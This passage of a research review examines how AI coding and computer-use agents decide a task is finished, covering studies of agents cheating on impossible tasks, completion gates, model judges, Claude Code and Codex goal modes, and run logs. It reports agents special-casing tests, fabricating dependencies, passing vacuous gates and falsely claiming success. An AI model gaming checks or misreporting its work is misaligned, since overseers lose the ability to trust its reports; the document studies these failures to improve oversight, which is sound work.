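| An AI reviewer will check the transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks with each added sentence and 29 without one, which rules out only a large loss of performance. Reminders are less reliable across models. Phan and colleagues found that reminders often reduced cheating substantially, but telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to do its own work raised its score.

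An agent that must keep going until the tests pass has no honest way to finish an impossible task. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help. On the conflicting software tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on the unaltered tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested the idea on eight newer models, using nine programming problems. The problems were solvable, but their tests contained errors or rejected some valid solutions. Gomez varied whether the agent had a tool for reporting a defect and whether it had a written policy against cheating.

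| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With only a short instruction in the prompt, and neither the tool nor the policy document, the rate was 16.9%. The combination had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved (52.5% with it and 50.6% without it), and the price per run was about the same. Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The remaining cheating came from two Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more than before when it had only the tool or only the policy. The experiment used just nine problems, so the result may not hold for other kinds of defect.

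*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that install software. Each task needed a package that the agent could not legitimately obtain. An agent called SetupX made a fake replacement in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with a rule in its prompt. Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. It made no fake replacements in 16 runs, though an agent that made them 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result. Transferring the remedy to SetupX and another existing agent, Repo2Run, required a dedicated reporting tool, and Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

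A loop can also have a second model inspect the finished work. In Ghosh's study, a Sonnet 5.5 judge caught all 55 cases of cheating and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. On the larger software tasks in ImpossibleBench, older Claude models caught only 42% to 65% of cheating, partly because they accepted plausible excuses for code that broke the specification.

Asking agents about their own work gave mixed results. When Ghosh requested a final report on what the user should know, the agents disclosed the special case all 55 times, although Sonnet and Opus, which accounted for 52 of those, had never mentioned it while working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that asking models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious did not reliably detect cheating. Ghosh's request was less accusatory, and the special case was plainly visible in the code. A disclosed shortcut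 is a good reason to reject the work, but a report that mentions no shortcuts is only a weak reason to accept it.

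## Tests of completion gates for agents

Under a completion gate, an agent can only propose that it has finished, and an outside check determines whether it has. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) compares this with software development, where a change must pass acceptance tests before it can go forward.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of how well agents control robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. The agents often had evidence that they had failed. A fresh judge given only the final images that the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

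### Evidence for every claim

*When May an Agent Stop?* describes a gate called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). It accepts an answer only if recorded tool results support every required part of it. The gate compares three documents:

- The contract lists the claims that the answer must contain, the calculations allowed, and the entities and dates that the evidence must cover. The agent cannot write or change it during the run.
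- The ledger records each tool result, with its source, its scope and whether the call succeeded.
- The certificate is what the agent submits when it proposes to stop. For each claim, it gives a value, the ledger entries behind it and the calculation that produced it.

Suppose an agent must report how much sales at a company's Leeds shop rose from May to June. The contract requires one number, June sales minus May sales, with both figures from Leeds. The ledger has three entries:

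| Entry | Shop | Month | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | May | 420 |
| 2 | Leeds | June | 465 |
| 3 | York | June | 480 |

The agent submits 45 and cites entries 1 and 2. A program that doesn't use a model confirms that both entries exist, came from successful calls and match the required shop and months. It then reruns the calculation, gets 465 − 420 = 45, and ends the run.

If the agent submits 54 with the same entries, the replay fails. If it submits 60 and cites entries 1 and 3, the arithmetic is right but one figure comes from the wrong shop. The program rejects both submissions and returns a code that gives the reason, so the agent can try again. It also rejects a bare statement that the work is done.

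The first test of ECT used eight faulty versions of each of 36 synthetic tasks, with faults such as a missing answer or an altered value. ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty cases, while stopping logic from an existing agent codebase accepted 252. The faults were designed to match the conditions that ECT checks, which favours it. Without the replay, ECT accepted all 36 cases with an altered value, but without the scope check it accepted only 12 of the 36 with the wrong entity or date, because its other checks caught the rest.

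### The closed-loop trial

A second trial let the agents respond to refusals. It used 22 new synthetic tasks. Each task had three runs that started from a finished state, where the record already supported the answer, and three that started from an unfinished state. Each run allowed four decisions and three more tool calls. The trial compared ECT with a controller from the same codebase, which tries once to rescue a stuck run, and with a model judge that read the whole record.

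| Stopping rule | Unsupported stops from unfinished states | Finished runs refused | Runs ending in a supported answer | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 1.09 |
| Model judge | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 1.99 |

ECT's zero in the first column follows almost directly from its design, because the trial counted the same kind of unsupported answer that the gate is built to refuse. ECT also refused none of the finished runs, which is more informative. The model judge often made both kinds of error.

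A gate can prevent an agent from finishing badly and still not help it get the work done. ECT accepted all 66 runs that began in a finished state, and these accounted for most of its 97 supported answers. Of the 66 runs that began unfinished, 31 reached a supported answer and 35 never did. The controller got 26 unfinished runs to a supported answer, and a difference of five is too small to show that ECT helps agents complete more work.

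On average, ECT used 0.90 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller and cost about a quarter of a US cent more.

The tasks came in only six forms, all with exact answers, and the trial used one model set-up. ECT also depends on the accuracy of the contract and of the program that fills the ledger. If the Leeds figures should exclude refunds but the contract omits this, ECT will approve a number that includes them. If the ledger is false, a valid certificate shows only that the answer follows from it.

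### Model judges as gates

Many tasks have no contract that lists in advance exactly what a finished answer must contain. A model judge can work from the original instructions instead. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on 108 long desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and calendars. When the agent proposed to stop, a separate model checked the saved files and application data against the instructions, without seeing the agent's account of its work. It could refuse and send the agent back to work up to three times. In one case, it found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events.

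The gate passed 28 of the 29 tasks that the agent completed perfectly, but it also passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. Only 14 of those 68 had faults that this kind of inspection should catch, such as a file in the wrong place. Most of the others had wrong values or faulty reasoning. The judge misread the source material in the same way as the agent, so it reached the same wrong answer. Without the gate, the agent completed 25 tasks perfectly instead of 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

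Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a gate that needed less compute on simulated customer service. The model that had done the work also judged whether it was complete. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not see the customer database. *TeamBench* (2026) used a separate model as the verifier in a team of agents and collected 1,083 verdicts.

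| Setting | Wrong or unfinished work not rejected | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | 68 of 76 (89%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| Retail customer service | 54 of 137 (39%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline customer service | 16 of 41 (39%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Agent teams | 49.4% | 6.6% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to rank the gates, but every gate missed at least a third of the bad work. The retail gate was still useful at under one cent per case, because it cut the share of cases that ended in a wrongly accepted result from 57% to 21%.

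Zhang and colleagues also point out that a refusal at the end of a run cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as refunding the wrong order. An action that is hard to reverse therefore has to be checked before the agent takes it.

### Checks written by models

A model can also write a program that checks the result, which would save people from writing one for every task. *Veritas* (2026) generated such programs for 33 command-line tasks. They rejected 97% of submissions that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88% to 96% of false rejects came from programs that rejected every submission.

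An agent can never satisfy a gate like that, so it will keep revising until its budget runs out. A developer can detect the problem by running the gate on a known correct solution, if one exists.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has models produce the evidence as well as the requirements. In six roles, they identify the claims in a completed run, work out what each claim requires, run checks and review the results. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, this method agreed with the official results more often than the best model judge in the comparison. It also raised an agent's success on three benchmarks when used inside the agent's loop. Unlike ECT, it has no trusted contract, so the models can overlook a requirement and nothing in the system would reveal the omission.

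### Limiting repairs across several steps

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies multi-step jobs in which each step has its own agent, gate and limit on attempts. When a step uses up its attempts, it can send the job back to an earlier step for repair. The earlier step and every step that depends on it then start again with a fresh set of attempts.

A job with several steps can run forever if each step has its own repair budget and restarts restore those budgets. Suppose a report goes through drafting and then fact-checking, and each step may order one repair. Fact-checking fails and sends the report back to drafting. If this restart restores the budgets, fact-checking can fail again and order another repair, and the cycle can continue indefinitely without either step exceeding its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of two steps that keep sending work back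 to each other. This also depends on restored budgets, because budgets that never refilled would eventually run out.

Their solution is one repair budget, R, for the whole job, which no restart restores. The steps can use all their attempts once before any repair and at most once more after each repair. If step v allows m_v attempts, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

Four steps of up to three attempts each allow 12 attempts per pass. With R = 2, the job can make the first pass and two repair passes, so the limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. An operator can calculate this before the job starts. The true maximum is often lower because a repair restarts only part of the job. If the four steps run in sequence and both repairs restart from the third step, the limit is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24.

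The proof assumes that every call to an agent or gate ends and that no step waits for a person. The program also has to keep the repair count in a permanent log, because a count held in memory would reset to zero after a crash and the job could then keep repairing without limit.

The limit on attempts guarantees only that the job stops. In one case, a loop used all its attempts and stopped as designed, but the agent's software had returned empty output every time and had never done any work.

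A limit in a settings file also has no effect unless the program enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own system checked the time limit only between attempts, so a loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on one attempt. When they fixed this, they discovered that 65 of their 69 loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, although a single turn by a real agent took a median of 48 seconds.

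### How a gate can pass bad work

A check can pass because the thing it should examine is missing, a fault known as vacuity. One gate in *Bounded Loops* required an accounting ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by emptying it. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but the gate did not check for it. The repaired gate also confirms that all the original transactions are still there.

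Some vacuous passes are harder to notice. Another gate checked documents for invented legal citations, using a list of known law reports both to find the citations and to check them. If an invented case cited a report missing from the list, the gate did not detect the citation, found nothing to check and passed the document.

The other fault is self-attestation, in which the party being checked supplies the value that the check tests. For example, the system required every approval from a gate to include a reason, but it tested whether the reason was empty by calling a function that belonged to the reason. A gate could therefore attach an empty reason with an altered function that returned some text, and the system would accept the approval.

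Requiring the reason to exist would not fix this, because an empty reason would still pass. The check has to use a value that the party being checked cannot control, in this case the programming language's own function. ECT follows the same principle when it recalculates the agent's answer from the ledger.

### Measured error rates of gates

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates by deliberately damaging work that a gate had accepted and running the gate again. Their catalogue contains 69 loops, for tasks such as checking contracts, reconciling accounts and fixing code, but the main measurement covers 57. They explain only 11 of the 12 exclusions. Their counts of gates by type add up to 68, so one loop appears to be missing from the records.

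The measurement exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted damaged work | 20 |
| Still accepted damaged work after a partial fix | 14 |
| Treated the agent's malformed file as a breakdown of the gate | 11 |
| Rejected sound work | 2 |

The paper sometimes counts these 47 defects as 47 gates, but one gate can have several defects. It also attributes all 47 to vacuity, but vacuity cannot explain the two false rejects. The 11 misreported files matter for stopping because a reported gate breakdown ends the run, when the agent should have had another chance to fix its file.

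After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions, which puts the false-accept rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence. However, the repairs were based on the same collection of damaged versions. Simple operations that emptied a file or replaced it with filler produced 171 of the 209. AI agents wrote the other 38 after reading each loop's purpose but not its gate.

The researchers then tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 damaged versions, or 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One was a data-processing agreement with all its clause headings but no text under them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a gate for another kind of document, but not in three similar gates.

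In the original count, the gates accepted 21 of 67 damaged versions. The researchers reviewed those 21 and removed seven because the damage had not broken the requirement. For example, one rule prohibited fixed delays in tests, and deleting a test's contents also deletes its delays. They describe no such review of the 46 rejected versions, so some of those may be mislabelled too.

The rates of zero and 23.3% both depend on the kinds of damage the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often a gate would pass a real agent's mistakes. The zero shows that the first collection could reveal no more faults in the gate. As with SpecBench's held-out tests, a gate needs testing on defects that were not used to design it.

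### Requiring both a fixed check and a judge

A fixed check misses any fault its rule does not cover, as *VReAct* (2026) notes, so some gates add a model judge. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) uses both to check an agent that writes mathematics in a formal language. When the task is to create a file, the file must exist, compile and contain no unfinished proofs before a model judges whether it meets the goal. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback and continues. The run ends as a failure after three consecutive replies in which the agent calls no tool and the task remains incomplete.

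Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge to a fixed check cannot raise the false-accept rate, however bad the judge is, as long as work must pass both. The pair can accept only work that the fixed check would have accepted alone. Someone who manipulates the judge with hidden instructions still has to satisfy the fixed check.

Requiring both checks to pass can increase false rejects, because correct work fails if either check rejects it. Suppose the fixed check accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers and rejects 2 of 100 correct ones, and the judge rejects 17 of the same 100 correct ones. Together they accept at most 10 wrong answers and reject between 17 and 19 correct ones. If either check could approve the work alone, false rejects could fall and false accepts could rise, because the judge could approve work that the fixed check had rejected.

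The proof does not cover the share of accepted answers that are wrong. As with repeated checks, that share can rise if the judge rejects a larger fraction of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and the fixed check passes all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 9% of accepted answers are then wrong. A judge that rejects 40% of the right answers but none of the wrong ones that passed the check raises that share to 14%. To decide whether a judge is worth adding, a developer has to measure how often it rejects right answers as well as how many wrong ones it catches.

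## How coding-agent products decide that work is finished

The documentation for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex describes how the stopping rules available to programmers are designed, but not how often they stop a run at the right time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to these rules give no false-accept or false-reject rates.

### The ordinary loop and the Ralph loop

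Microsoft summarises the ordinary agent loop in a few lines of pseudo-code. Whenever the model's reply calls tools, the program runs them and calls the model again with the results. The loop ends when the model has finished and calls no more tools.

The model therefore stops on its own judgment. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes the ordinary Claude Code loop as ending when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. A turn is the work between a prompt and the agent's final reply, and it can include dozens of tool calls.

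Some programmers use a script to restart the agent after it stops, a technique nicknamed "Ralph Wiggum" or the Ralph loop. Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. The script starts a fresh agent, which has notes and files from earlier runs but no memory of the conversation.
2. The agent picks an unfinished task from a list, writes the code and runs the tests.
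3. If the tests pass, the agent saves the change and marks the task as done.
4. The script searches the agent's output for an agreed phrase, such as the word COMPLETE between two tags. If it finds the phrase, it stops. Otherwise, it returns to step 1.

Osmani's sample script has no iteration limit, so it would run forever if the phrase never appeared. Working versions also stop after a maximum number of iterations.

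The phrase shows only that the agent claimed to be finished. The sample script also accepts it anywhere in the output, so an agent that quoted its instructions could end the loop by accident. Hermes Agent, another product, reduces that risk by telling the agent to put its phrase on its own line at the end of its reply. According to Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, a user can also cap the number of runs or set a condition based on evidence.

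Hermes also uses a kind of convergence test, but only to decide how long to wait between runs. While the agent's replies stay the same, the wait doubles from one minute up to a maximum of 15. It returns to one minute as soon as a reply differs. This suits a loop that is waiting for an outside process, such as a long data migration, because an unchanged reply does not mean the work is done.

### Claude Code's /goal command

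The /goal command gives the decision to a second model. In the version that Anthropic documented in November 2026, it works like this:

1. The user types /goal and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Claude starts work immediately, with the condition as its instruction.
2. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, the evaluator.
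3. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason.

| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | Claude starts another turn, with the reason as guidance |
| Met | Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed |

According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the default evaluator on Anthropic's own service is a version of Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Claude Code postpones the evaluation if a sub-agent (a helper the main agent started) or a background command is still running at the end of a turn.

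The evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. A condition about tests works because Claude runs them and the results appear there. But if Claude then edits the code and ends its turn, the latest test results are from an earlier version of the code, and the evaluator has to detect this from the order of events.

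Access to the files would not guarantee a correct verdict, since the judge in *StateAct* inspected them and still passed most of the imperfect results.

The "impossible" verdict lets the agent stop when it cannot complete a task honestly. It also creates another way to stop too early, because the evaluator could mistake a difficult task for an impossible one.

### Limits on a /goal run

Claude Code sets no default limit on the number of turns. A user who wants one has to write it into the condition, for example by adding "or stop after 20 turns". Claude then reports its progress towards the limit each turn, and the same evaluator model that judges the work also judges from the conversation whether the run has reached the limit.

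This arrangement can also make it unclear how a run ended, because none of the three verdicts means "out of turns". If the condition is "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns", the evaluator could reasonably return "met" after turn 20 with tests still failing, and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. The user would have to read the evaluator's reason to find out that the run had reached the turn limit.

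Claude Code automatically stops the loop if Claude keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool. It then prints a warning and returns control to the user. This cutoff stops an agent that only repeats that it has finished, but not one that runs the same failing test every turn, because running a test is tool use.

Some errors also end or pause a run. Claude Code clears the goal if the account has no credit left, the login fails, the model is unavailable or the conversation has grown too long to compress. After a temporary fault such as an overloaded server, it retries up to three times and then pauses the goal. When it hits a usage limit, it pauses the goal without retrying.

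When a user resumes a closed session, Claude Code restores an active goal but resets its turn count, timer and token count. The status display then covers only the work since the session resumed, so a user who wants to limit the whole job has to keep track of the earlier totals.

### Stop hooks and /loop

A hook is a check or command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding, and it can send Claude back to work. The /goal command is a temporary Stop hook that uses a model to judge whether the goal has been met. A user can instead write a permanent Stop hook that runs a script, such as one that runs the tests.

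| | /goal | Stop hook with a script | /loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the next turn | The end of the last turn | The end of the last turn | A time interval |
| Who or what decides to stop | A small model | The script | The user or Claude |
| Evidence for the decision | The conversation | Anything the script can check | What the user or Claude has seen |
| Where it applies | The current session | Every session the settings file covers | The current session |
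| Automatic cutoff | Several turns without tool use | Eight refusals in a row without a tool call | Seven days |

A script gives a firmer check than a model reading a conversation, but small mistakes can disable it. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that a script blocks an action by returning exit code 2 when it finishes. For most kinds of hook, other error codes let the action proceed by default. Many test programs return 1 when a test fails, so the script has to convert that to a 2. If it passes on the 1, Claude could stop with broken code.

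Anthropic's suggested protection against endless refusals has a similar weakness. If a Stop hook has already sent Claude back to work, the sample script lets it stop without repeating the check, so Claude can finish after one refusal even if the tests still fail. A script that repeats its check every time is stricter, but Claude Code overrides it after eight refusals in a row without a tool call. The user can raise that limit.

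Anthropic also offers an experimental agent hook, in which a separate agent reads files and runs commands before it gives a verdict. By default, the agent has 60 seconds and up to 50 turns of tool use. Anthropic recommends scripts instead for production work.

The /loop command is meant for recurring jobs, such as checking every five minutes whether a proposed code change has new comments. The user can set the interval or let Claude choose a wait of one minute to one hour after each run. When Claude sets the pace, it can also end the loop once the task is complete. Otherwise the loop continues until the user cancels it or, as Anthropic documents, it expires after seven days. A five-minute loop in a session that stayed open could run about 2,000 times before expiring, so the seven-day limit is a weak control on spending.

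### Goal mode in Codex

OpenAI's Codex also has a /goal command, but the agent judges its own work. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the first instruction and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition. OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for that confidence and mentions no separate evaluator. A goal can also stop because Codex pauses or needs more input.

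OpenAI's Codex guide tells users to think of a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor", but gives no error rate to support this advice. Agents often claim success after they have failed, so users have good reason to check the result. The guide also recommends naming the commands that prove progress and asking Codex to report what it has verified.

Neither of these OpenAI guides mentions a token or turn budget, so the details come from outside accounts. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes the April release as a version of the Ralph loop that ends when Codex judges the goal complete or uses up a configured token budget. The budget is optional, according to *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), a reading of the program's code.

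*Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that when Codex runs out of tokens, the program inserts an instruction to wrap up and summarise instead of stopping mid-task. It then labels the goal "budget_limited", while a goal that passes Codex's completion audit is labelled "achieved". These labels distinguish a run that ended for lack of tokens from a success, which the three verdicts in Claude Code may fail to do.

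When each agent has its own token budget, adding sub-agents raises the total a run can use. A main agent and four sub-agents, each limited to one million tokens, could use five million without breaking any limit. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, August 2026) describes a test version of Codex in which the main agent and all its sub-agents share one budget. The program reminds the agents as the budget runs down and stops the work in an orderly way when it runs out. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly gave a multi-step job a single repair budget.

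These outside accounts date from April to August 2026, and OpenAI has released many versions since. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to goal mode between 27 October and 18 November, but that period excludes September and most of October.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework harness

Microsoft's Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents. Its harness, which Microsoft (2026) presented in July, includes a to-do list, approval requests and activity records by default, plus an optional outer loop that runs the agent again. The developer supplies a function that decides after each run whether to continue, and can also cap the number of runs. One ready-made function keeps the loop running until the to-do list is empty, which works only if the list covers the whole job and its entries are accurate.

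According to a design record from Dev Leader, a site for software developers, the loop returns its latest response when it reaches its cap, even if no evaluator has accepted that response.

Each pass through this loop is also a complete run of the agent, including its tool calls. If the first run sends an email and the evaluator rejects the result, the second run may send the email again. Dev Leader's record therefore requires either that tools affecting the outside world be safe to repeat or that the application filter out duplicate actions.

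### Rewriting a vague goal

Suppose a programmer working on an online shop tells a coding agent to "make the checkout faster". Almost any change could meet this goal, and no result would clearly complete it. Anthropic recommends that a goal specify a measurable end state, how to prove it has been reached, and any constraints that matter. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026) lists nearly the same parts for Codex.

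Shi uses a checkout target of 120 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, which means that 95% of requests finish within that time. A fuller goal built on that target could read:

> The checkout benchmark shows a 95th-percentile time below 120 milliseconds in three consecutive runs, and all tests pass. Run the benchmark and the tests after the last code change and show the output. Do not change either, and list every file changed since the starting version. If you cannot reach the target within these constraints, stop and explain why. Stop after 20 turns even if you have not reached the target, and report it as missed.

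| Part of the goal | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Below 120 milliseconds | The agent stops after a trivial improvement, or keeps going because the checkout could always be faster |
| Three consecutive runs | One lucky measurement ends the loop |
| All tests pass | The agent makes the checkout faster by breaking it |
| Run both after the last change and show the output | The evaluator accepts an unsupported claim or an out-of-date result |
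| No changes to the benchmark or tests, with a list of changed files | The agent makes the target easier to reach |
| Stop and explain | An impossible target pushes the agent towards cheating |
| Stop after 20 turns | The run continues indefinitely |
| Report a missed target | The user mistakes the end of the run for success |

In both products, a model still has to judge whether the run has met these terms. In Claude Code, the programmer could make the check firmer by putting the benchmark, the tests and the comparison of changed files into a Stop hook script. In Codex, a token budget would add a limit that does not depend on the model counting turns correctly.

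The agent could still meet the rewritten goal by storing ready-made answers to the benchmark's requests, much as the agent in *SpecBench* stored expected outputs instead of writing a compiler. A held-out benchmark with different requests would expose this.

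## What records of agent runs show about stopping

Most of the experiments above tested a particular stopping rule. Researchers can also read the logs of finished runs and check whether each one ended at the right time. Four studies from 2026 did this, each with between 361 and 3,132 runs. All the runs came from benchmarks, where a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. Records from real use are mostly incident reports, which describe single cases and can't show how often agents stop at the wrong time.

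### Claims of success

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361 runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets and changing system settings. One model, Qwen3.7-Plus, checked whether each task was possible, wrote a plan, then operated the computer for up to 100 steps. A run counted as a failure if the benchmark's scoring program gave it less than 0.99 out of 1.

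The agent solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 331 runs, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were correct. The system had no completion gate, and its "verifying" stage accepted every claim without checking anything.

The 64 false claims make up 90% of the failures. Users can expect a report that a task is done to be true about four times in five, but the agent will hardly ever tell them that it failed. It had a tool for declaring failure and never used it in roughly 9,100 calls. In one run it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done.

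Claims became less reliable as runs grew longer. Those made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after fifty steps. The extra steps may not have caused the decline, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often. Either way, the number of steps is easy to record, and a developer who can check only some claims could start with those from the longest runs.

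Impossible tasks test whether an agent gives up when it should. The OSWorld tasks in this set include 27 impossible ones. The first stage correctly refused 20 of them, at less than a cent each, and refused no task that could be done. It missed the other seven, and the agent worked on those for an average of 31 steps, at about 37 cents each, and claimed success on all of them. The first stage was limited to 20 turns, and on 14 tasks it used them all without reaching a verdict. The program then treated those tasks as possible, and the final report did not show that the check was incomplete.

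A much smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in only 44.9% of its 214 claims on the same tasks, but it declared failure 142 times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the stronger agent less likely to report trouble. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only two systems, which also differ in tools and training. The smaller model's counts also overlap. Its claims, its declared failures and the 147 runs that reached the step limit add up to 503, but there were only 361 runs, so some of the declared failures may come from runs that the limit ended.

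### Quitting near the end

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit because a right-or-wrong score gives the same result for an agent that stops just short of the goal and one that has barely started. The study gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline, with a limit of 90 minutes. An automatic grader scored several parts of each task and averaged the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. A run counted as solved if its reward was at least 0.95.

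The agent ended 124 of the unsolved runs before time ran out. Li and colleagues call such an ending a false finish only if the reward had reached 0.75, which it had in 14 runs. In the other 110, the agent quit with more of the work undone. Kimi K2.6's early exits had an average reward of 0.11.

Half of the 14 false finishes come from one task. Seven models stopped on it with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The sample is therefore too small to compare models, and something about that task may have misled all seven.

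The agents also could not see what they had missed. Most of the reward depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or missing values, while the visible checks cover file formats and a few simple examples. An agent that passed every visible check had some reason to think it was finished. But it also had time to try harder inputs of its own, and Li and colleagues treat the failure to do so as weak self-verification.

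The paper's totals do not quite agree. Seventeen models and 46 tasks make 782 runs, and 50 were solved, which should leave 732 unsolved. However, the analysis of how runs ended covers only 660. The missing 72 would match the combined unsolved runs of Grok 4.5, the best model, and one of the two GPT models tied for second place, so the analysis may leave out both models.

*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines false completion in a third way, as an attempt in which the agent declares success although the final state does not meet the task's conditions. The researchers trained a small model to operate phone apps and gave it three attempts at each of 1,044 benchmark tasks, in browser copies of real apps. A program checked the final state, and the researchers sorted the failures by how they ended.

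| Study | What counts as a false finish | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | The agent claims success, and the benchmark scores the run below 0.99 | 64 of 331 claims |
| Li and colleagues | The agent ends the run itself, with a reward from 0.75 to just under 0.95 | 14 of 124 unsolved runs that the agent ended |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent declares success, and the final state fails the task's conditions | 10.2% of 3,132 attempts |

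The first and third definitions are close. As a share of all runs, Kumar and colleagues' figure is 17.7%, compared with 10.2% for the phone agent. Half of the phone agent's failures ended at the action limit before it had declared anything, so its lower figure does not mean it reported failures more honestly. Li and colleagues' definition does not require a claim, and it excludes the agents that most misjudged how much work remained. The rate depends heavily on how strict the standard for "finished" is, as it does for the models in RefineBench, which mostly stopped with requirements unmet.

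### Running into the limit

An agent can also run too long without finishing, either by repeating itself or by trying one failing approach after another. *Diagnosing with Insights* classifies these loops separately from continuing after the work is done. Its dataset cannot be used to estimate how common either failure is, because the researchers inserted the failures into runs that had originally succeeded.

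| Study | Limit per run | Failed runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 100 steps | 6 of 71 (8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 30, 45 or 60 actions | 613 of about 1,220 (50%) |
| Li and colleagues | 90 minutes | 518 of 660 (78%) |

These shares depend heavily on how tight the time limit is. Li and colleagues ran a model under the same limit and adjusted their tasks until the tasks were hard but still solvable, which made a large number of timeouts almost inevitable.

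Wang and colleagues found that runs that hit their limit had rarely failed for lack of time. They had confirmed beforehand that each kind of task could be completed within its limit. Of the 613 failed attempts that reached the limit, 511 had made no measurable progress, recorded as a new checkpoint, in their last ten actions. When the researchers let all 613 continue for 15 more actions, only 18 succeeded, which would have raised the overall success rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

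The fifteen extra actions extended the limit by a quarter to a half, so the test does not rule out a benefit from a much higher limit. In *CURA*, the agent had solved 77.0% of the 361 tasks by step 50 and 80.3% by step 100, so doubling the limit gained about 12 tasks. Removing the 100-step limit could have gained at most six more, because only six failed runs reached it. Kumar and colleagues read the logs of those six runs and found that four were stuck in loops. Three kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps, and the fourth retyped one piece of code five times. The other two runs were still making varied progress.

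A few extra minutes would seldom have been enough even on the long command-line tasks, where more time might matter most because the agents were still working when the 90 minutes ran out. The average reward of those runs was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model.

This evidence favours extending a limit only for runs that have recently made progress. In *Trace2World*, that would have meant extending 102 attempts instead of 613. The evidence does not justify stopping every run after ten actions without a checkpoint, because the 511 attempts are all failures. Such a rule would also stop any successful run with a similar gap, and Wang and colleagues do not count those. A deployed agent would also need its own checkpoints, such as completed items on a task list, because real work lacks the ones a benchmark defines.

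### Why repetition is a poor alarm

A simpler idea is to stop an agent when it starts repeating itself. Kumar and colleagues tried a rule that looks for a loop when all three of these conditions hold:

- the same sequence of three actions has occurred at least three times
- those occurrences span more than 40 steps
- at most 8 of the last 20 actions are new

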